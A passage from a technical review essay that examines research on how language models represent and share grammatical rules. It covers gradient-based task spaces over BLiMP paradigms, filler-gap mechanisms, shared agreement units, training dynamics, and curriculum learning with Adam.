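The published averages fit this explanation well. Transfer scores range from −1 to 1, so a mean of .05 with a standard deviation of 1.0 is possible only if nearly every score is at one extreme or the other. Suppose the seven filler-gap paradigms form two groups, with perfect transfer within each group and complete interference between them. Groups of five and two would give 11 pairs at 1 and 10 pairs at −1, for a mean of .048. Groups of four and three would give −.14, and groups of six and one would give .43. In five of the BLiMP paradigms, the acceptable sentence has "that" where the unacceptable one has "who" or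 "what", and in the other two this is reversed.

This explanation is an inference from the example sentences and the averages, and Weber and colleagues did not test it. The mean alone does not identify which two paradigms stand apart. The paper's vocabulary controls can't rule the explanation out, because two paradigms that contrast "that" with "who" share a lot of vocabulary whether they reward the same word or opposite ones. A better control would score each pair of paradigms 1 if they reward the same word and −1 if they reward opposite words. Researchers could also check whether tuning makes "that" more probable after verbs in ordinary text.

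Word preferences are a less plausible explanation for the results on determiner-noun agreement, because the right choice there depends on another word. "That" goes with "store" and "those" with "horses", so a general preference for "that" would help with "store" but hurt with "horses". The positive results for agreement therefore look more secure than the negative ones for filler-gap dependencies and irregular forms.

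### Do larger models have one filler-gap mechanism?

Studies that intervene inside a model can avoid some of this problem because they can measure the model's predictions at the gap itself. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) examined seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked". The study used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

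After "I know who the man liked", a model should predict a full stop, and after "I know that the man liked" it should predict an object such as "him". Boguraev and colleagues looked for a single direction in the model's activations that encodes this difference. They took the value along that direction from one sentence, inserted it into the other, and measured whether the prediction changed accordingly. To test whether different constructions share the direction, they found it using some constructions and applied it to one they had held out.

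It worked far better on the held-out constructions than on two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. The effect was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy ("who" with "who" rather than "what"), even though animacy plays no part in the usual grammatical account. The mechanisms for common constructions also tended to transfer to rarer ones. Relative clauses were an exception, since they are very frequent but had little influence on the others.

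Kumon and Yanaka doubt that this method is reliable. A direction they found with one set of words and templates failed on sentences built from new ones, which suggests that the training had picked up peculiarities of the data. They instead used activation patching, which copies activations from one sentence to another and requires no training. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the same three attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) were important in all the filler-gap constructions. Amplifying these heads improved or maintained accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap paradigms.

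Amplification also noticeably improved performance on island effects, binding, NPIs and quantifiers, and on subject-verb agreement when other words came between the subject and the verb. The heads may therefore track dependencies between parts of a sentence in general, rather than filler-gap dependencies alone.

These results make it unlikely that language models inevitably split filler-gap dependencies into conflicting rules. But the models in these studies are at least five times larger, so the results don't show that the conflict in the 2024 maps is an artefact. Boguraev and colleagues note that an earlier study of LSTMs found little generalisation between filler-gap constructions. Running FTGD on one of the Pythia models would help separate the effects of method and size.

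### Which rules share units?

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues addressed almost the same question as the 2024 paper, using the same 67 paradigms but a different method. They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each paradigm, they identified the 1 percent of units (individual values in the output of the model's layers) whose activation at the end of the sentence differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

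The selection of units was fairly consistent. When the researchers split a paradigm's sentences in half and repeated the search on each half, the two sets of units overlapped by 63 to 95 percent, depending on the paradigm. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for randomly chosen units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek.

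Agreement rules again stood out for how many units they shared. Two determiner-noun paradigms shared 69 percent of their units on average, two subject-verb paradigms 40 percent, and two anaphor paradigms ("themselves" against "herself") 23 percent. Even paradigms from different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 percent, whereas agreement paradigms shared 6 to 8 percent with unrelated rules. However, the agreement units also overlapped by 13 percent with units found using sentences in which the researchers had only replaced a noun or verb with another of similar frequency. Some of the sharing may therefore reflect a general response to unexpected words.

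Both methods find shared structure in determiner-noun and subject-verb agreement, which is good evidence because they were applied to different models and measure different things. Their results differ for quantifiers, which had an average transfer of .48 in the largest of the 2024 models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found very little overlap among quantifiers and doubt that they form a meaningful category for the models. Irregular forms also shared few units, even though FTGD produced extreme interference for them.

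The measures could give different results for several reasons. The choice between "hid" and "hidden" arises at the verb, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the sentence. They also ignored whether an activation was positive or negative, so their overlap measure does not separate help from interference. Their ablations show that units matter for the paradigm used to select them, but not how much the units shared between agreement rules contribute to both.

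### Is there a general signal for grammaticality?

If a model had a single internal signal that something is wrong with a sentence, training on any rule might strengthen that signal and make unrelated rules appear similar. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) reports evidence of such a signal in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

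Weber, Jumelet and colleagues averaged a model's activations over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction for classifying new sentences. They fitted a direction to each of 40 BLiMP paradigms and tested it on all 40. With activations from the end of the sentence, the test succeeded for 94 percent of the combinations in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but for only 8 percent in the smallest model. Excluding combinations in which both paradigms belong to the same phenomenon reduced the success rate by only 2.2 percent on average.

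Shared words and similar sentence lengths explained only a small part of this. The direction also worked when Li and Kim fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so it reflects more than how likely a sentence is. This general signal can exist alongside more specific ones, since accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 6.6 percent at the end of the sentence and 14 percent at the word where the error becomes clear.

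Such a signal could raise the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients, but only if FTGD changes the parameters that produce it. Li and Kim did not test whether the models use the direction when predicting words. Even if they do, raising every pair's similarity by the same amount would not change the correlation with BLiMP's phenomena. The maps would be misleading only if the signal were stronger for some paradigms than for others, because those paradigms would then look related regardless of their grammar. The signal probably had little influence in the 2024 models, since transfer within binding and argument structure was close to zero and a strong general signal should have produced improvement there too.

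### Testing theories of grammar

Weber and colleagues suggest that linguists could use task spaces to test contested theories. A linguist would tabulate which constructions a theory treats as alike, then correlate the table with the measured task space. The paper makes this kind of comparison only with BLiMP's own phenomena.

BLiMP divides agreement into three phenomena, with 16 paradigms in total, but the results of Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest that they form one larger family. This could be tested without new data by comparing BLiMP's division with a hypothesis space that marks all 120 pairs of agreement paradigms as similar. For NPIs, Kumon and Yanaka describe a disagreement between early accounts, which explain all licensing by downward entailment, and later ones, which distinguish NPIs by how strict their requirements are. Testing this would require new minimal pairs because BLiMP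 covers too few contexts.

Each paradigm appears in 66 pairs, so the 2,211 values are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. Researchers can instead shuffle the paradigm labels repeatedly and check how often a random arrangement matches the map equally well. A good match would be evidence about the model, but linguists would need separate evidence that speakers organise their grammar in the same way.

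FTGD could also map languages by treating each one as a task and measuring, for example, whether training on Czech agreement helps or harms agreement in Russian. MultiBLiMP, a test set that Jumelet and two colleagues released in 2025, has minimal pairs for subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used it to compare agreement units in Gemma across languages. The overlap ranged from 72 percent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, it was higher for languages with more similar syntax. Related languages also share many words and word endings, so an FTGD study across languages would need vocabulary controls at least as strict as those for English.

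## How does the sharing between rules change during training?

Weber and colleagues saved nine checkpoints (copies of a model at different points in its training) for each model size, at epochs 0 to 5, 10, 15 and 20, and built a task space for each checkpoint. The task spaces changed surprisingly little during training. After only a few epochs, the gradient similarities between paradigms correlated very highly with those in the finished model. The match with BLiMP's phenomena kept improving, but slowly, within a range of roughly .30 to .45.

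The subspaces changed more. Their average size grew throughout training, within a plotted range of 0.5 to 2.5 percent of the parameters. Overlap between subspaces rose both within and across phenomena, but was higher within them. Gradient alignment rose selectively for paradigms from the same phenomenon, and did so faster and further in the larger models. Weber and colleagues conclude that a model first learns each rule in its own small set of parameters, and that processing then becomes more distributed and more shared between related rules.

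This seems to conflict with a common view of learning as compression, in which a trained model needs fewer dimensions for a task because it has found more efficient rules. In response, Weber and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dimension. The extrinsic dimension is the number of parameters that take part in learning a task, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent adjustments the task requires. For example, when someone walks diagonally up a ramp, all three of their coordinates change, but their distance along the ramp is enough to describe the movement, so the extrinsic dimension is three and the intrinsic dimension is one. Weber and colleagues suggest that spreading a task over more parameters allows more sharing between rules, which could lower the intrinsic dimension.

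They measured only the extrinsic dimension, so this remains a hypothesis. Compression also may not be steady. According to *Logic Before Language* (2026), a 2025 study by Li and colleagues found a warm-up phase, then an "entropy-seeking" phase in which a model's activations spread over more dimensions, and then a "compression-seeking" phase.

### Do the subspaces really grow?

A parameter is included in a subspace if its gradient differential exceeds 0.001, and this cut-off stays the same throughout training. A parameter with a differential of 0.0006 is excluded. If every differential doubled, it would reach 0.0012 and be included, even though the task would be no more widely distributed than before.

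There is some reason to expect the differentials to grow during training, because a model barely distinguishes the two sentences early on and so probably has small differentials. Weber and colleagues do not report whether they grew, but they could use a relative cut-off, finding for each checkpoint the smallest set of parameters that accounts for, say, 80 percent of the gradient mass. If that set also grew, the case for distributed processing would be much stronger.

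The subspaces overlap more than their growth alone would explain. The plotted overlaps are roughly 5 to 10 percent. If two subspaces each contained a fraction p of the parameters, chosen at random, their expected Jaccard similarity would be about p / (2 − p). This is 0.25 percent when each subspace contains 0.5 percent of the parameters, and 1.3 percent when each contains 2.5 percent.

But random choice is an easy baseline to beat, because some parameters probably have large gradients for almost any sentence, and many of these may represent words. Going by the published layer sizes, the three layers of the smallest model contain only about 2.4 million of its 27 million parameters. Nearly all the rest must be in the tables that store a list of numbers for each vocabulary item. In the largest model, the layers contain about three quarters of the parameters. Overlap in the smallest model could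 therefore largely reflect shared vocabulary, and comparing overlap percentages across model sizes is risky. Weber and colleagues could check this by reporting overlap for the layers alone.

The rise in gradient alignment is better evidence of sharing, since cosine similarity does not depend on the size of the gradients. (The plot's axis is labelled cosine similarity, but Weber and colleagues describe the quantity in the caption as an inner product, which would grow with the gradients.) Even so, alignment could rise without any new sharing. If early differentials are noisy, the noise hides existing similarities. As the noise decreases, related paradigms will look more aligned while unrelated ones stay near zero, which is much the same pattern as in the plot. Splitting each paradigm's sentences in half and comparing the two gradients would show how much noise there is at each checkpoint.

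### Does learning happen in stages?

Weber and colleagues contrast their stable maps with human learning, in which new patterns emerge as a child's knowledge deepens. They say language learning in models has no such sharp shifts, but their checkpoints are too far apart to rule out early ones. A model is trained on the entire text, about 103 million words, between one early checkpoint and the next.

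In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at this period in BERT models, which learn by filling in missing words. They saved 29 checkpoints from the first 20,000 updates. At each one, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the model's activations. The probes' performance rose steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, within the first 0.5 percent of training. By then the models had processed about 133 million tokens. If the 2024 models learned at a similar rate, most of this phase would have ended by the end of the first epoch.

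Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared tasks by measuring the angles between the subspaces that their probes used. They found linguistically sensible similarities throughout training, which agrees with the stable maps of 2024. But these similarities were strongest between about 10,000 and 100,000 updates, then weakened as the tasks specialised. Weber and colleagues instead found that sharing kept increasing, perhaps because their training stopped too early for the tasks to specialise. Their models were trained on about two billion words in total, counting repetitions. The BERT models that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied had processed about 1.3 billion tokens after 100,000 updates, when 95 percent of their training still remained. The disagreement could also come from the different measures, since probes measure information in the activations, while gradients describe how the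 parameters would change.

Some of the similarities in *Subspace Chronicles* were present before training. An untrained network has not learned any grammar, so these similarities must come from the test data or the structure of the network. Comparing every later task space with one from an untrained model would show how much of the pattern the model learned.

The early phase also occurs in models other than BERT. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) applied the same probes to 50 training runs of Pythia models, which predict the next word. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters, and each run had 154 checkpoints. Linguistic information increased rapidly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 at every size. How fast the subspaces shifted roughly followed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, so the training schedule may explain part of the apparent phase.

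These step numbers don't carry over directly to the 2024 models. By step 1,000, a Pythia model has trained on about two billion tokens, roughly as many as the 2024 models did in all 20 epochs. But each Pythia update uses 1,024 sequences of text, compared with 16 in the 2024 paper, so the 2024 models probably made their first 1,000 updates well within the first epoch.

Two studies used crosscoders to examine what changes inside the models during this period. Crosscoders are auxiliary networks that break down the activations from several checkpoints into a shared list of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, compared 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000. The direction representing a feature after this point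 was nearly at right angles to its earlier direction, and then rotated only gradually.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked subject-verb agreement in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Accuracy rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. At first, the important features included detectors for fragments such as "-ans" (as in "vans"). Later ones responded to whole classes, such as plural nouns for people, and new features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off. The choice of checkpoints can affect these findings, and the researchers labelled the features by hand, which involves some judgement.

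These results are compatible with the stable task spaces, because the studies measured different things. Turning a paper map changes the direction of each city from the reader, but not the distances between cities. Similarly, a model's features could rotate together, or be replaced by new ones, without changing which rules are similar. The evidence from 2024 therefore supports the narrower claim that the relations between BLiMP's paradigms were stable from one epoch to the next.

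Even that might not hold for other tasks. Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important features for number agreement two languages shared in BLOOM, a multilingual model. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose considerably by 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints.

BLiMP also tests mostly things that models learn early. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), the BLiMP accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model levelled off well before the model scored above chance on understanding constructions such as "let alone". *CxMP* (2026) reports a similar delay for the meaning of constructions in OLMo-2 models. A task space that included tests of such meanings might reorganise later in training.

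### Do stable maps explain why curricula fail?

Curriculum learning means presenting training examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to difficult. It has had little success in language model pre-training. Weber and colleagues suggest that their stable maps might explain this, because if the pattern of generalisation never shifts, changing the data during training has no benefit.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the maps alone, because the order in which two tasks are learned can matter even when the relation between them is stable. Addition is always relevant to multiplication, for example, yet a child may still learn multiplication more easily after addition. Weber and colleagues also built their maps only from models trained without a curriculum, so they don't know whether a different order would have produced different maps.

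An earlier paper by the same four authors and Paul Michel, *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023), points to a different explanation. They reproduced a method in which a "teacher" network assigns a weight to each training example. The method sped up learning, but the advantage disappeared when they chose a better learning rate. When they gave every example in a batch the same average weight, so that the teacher no longer distinguished easy examples from difficult ones, the method worked just as well as before.

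The benefit came from Adam, which keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the second average changes much more slowly than the first. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time and then doubles. Twenty updates later, the first average is about 1.88, but the square root of the second is only 1.03, so the update is about 1.8 times its normal size. The teacher's weights grew during training, which made the gradients grow and so had the same effect as temporarily raising the learning rate. When the researchers made both averages change at the same speed, the benefit disappeared.

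They found the same effect with simpler curricula, which ordered the examples by length or loss. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after 750 updates of fine-tuning to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Order of examples | Low learning rate | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 77.8 | 87.6 |
| By length | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| By loss | 84.2 | 79.5 |

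Both curricula helped when the learning rate was too low and hurt when it was right. This explains how a useless curriculum can appear to work. Experiments directly support this explanation, unlike the one based on stable maps. But those experiments mostly involved image classification and fine-tuning, so some order might still help in pre-training.

### Changing the content instead of the order

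The content of the training text can matter even if its order doesn't. Renduchintala and Bhatia improved performance on eight of nine weak BLiMP paradigms by using targeted documents for 1 percent of the training text, and they kept this mixture constant throughout training. Their models made 20 passes over the text and were trained on almost as much text in total as the 2024 models.

A few examples were sometimes enough to raise accuracy sharply. One paradigm tests reflexives in sentences like "It's herself that Ann admires". Replacing 0.01 percent of the text, which added about 30 relevant sentences, raised accuracy on this paradigm from 37.2 to 72.3 percent. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scores 49.6 percent on it. But more examples did not always help. For NPIs in the scope of "only", accuracy was 41.9 percent with 0.01 percent of targeted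 text, 31.0 percent with 0.1 percent, and 69.4 percent with 1 percent.

The detailed results are also relevant to the conflict between filler-gap paradigms in which "that" is correct and those in which "what" or "who" is correct. Renduchintala and Bhatia targeted a paradigm of the second kind, in which a relative clause separates the filler from the gap. The table compares their model with one trained on web text alone and one that received random synthetic documents.

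| Paradigm | Web text only | Random documents | Targeted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, with relative clause (target) | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
| Gap, without relative clause | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| No gap, with relative clause | 97.5 | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| No gap, without relative clause | 95.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

The target improved by about 17 points, while the opposing paradigms lost only a few. So a small model can get better at one kind of sentence without the severe interference that FTGD produced, at least when it learns from varied documents alongside ordinary text. But the other gap paradigm did not improve, which gives no sign that the model learned a more general rule.

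Small differences in these results are hard to interpret. Accuracy on "only" as a licensor of NPIs rose from 55.1 to over 90 percent in six of the nine targeted models, but five of those six targeted other phenomena, such as islands or reflexives. In a task space, such increases would look like transfer between unrelated rules. Repeating each run with different random starting points would show which increases are real.
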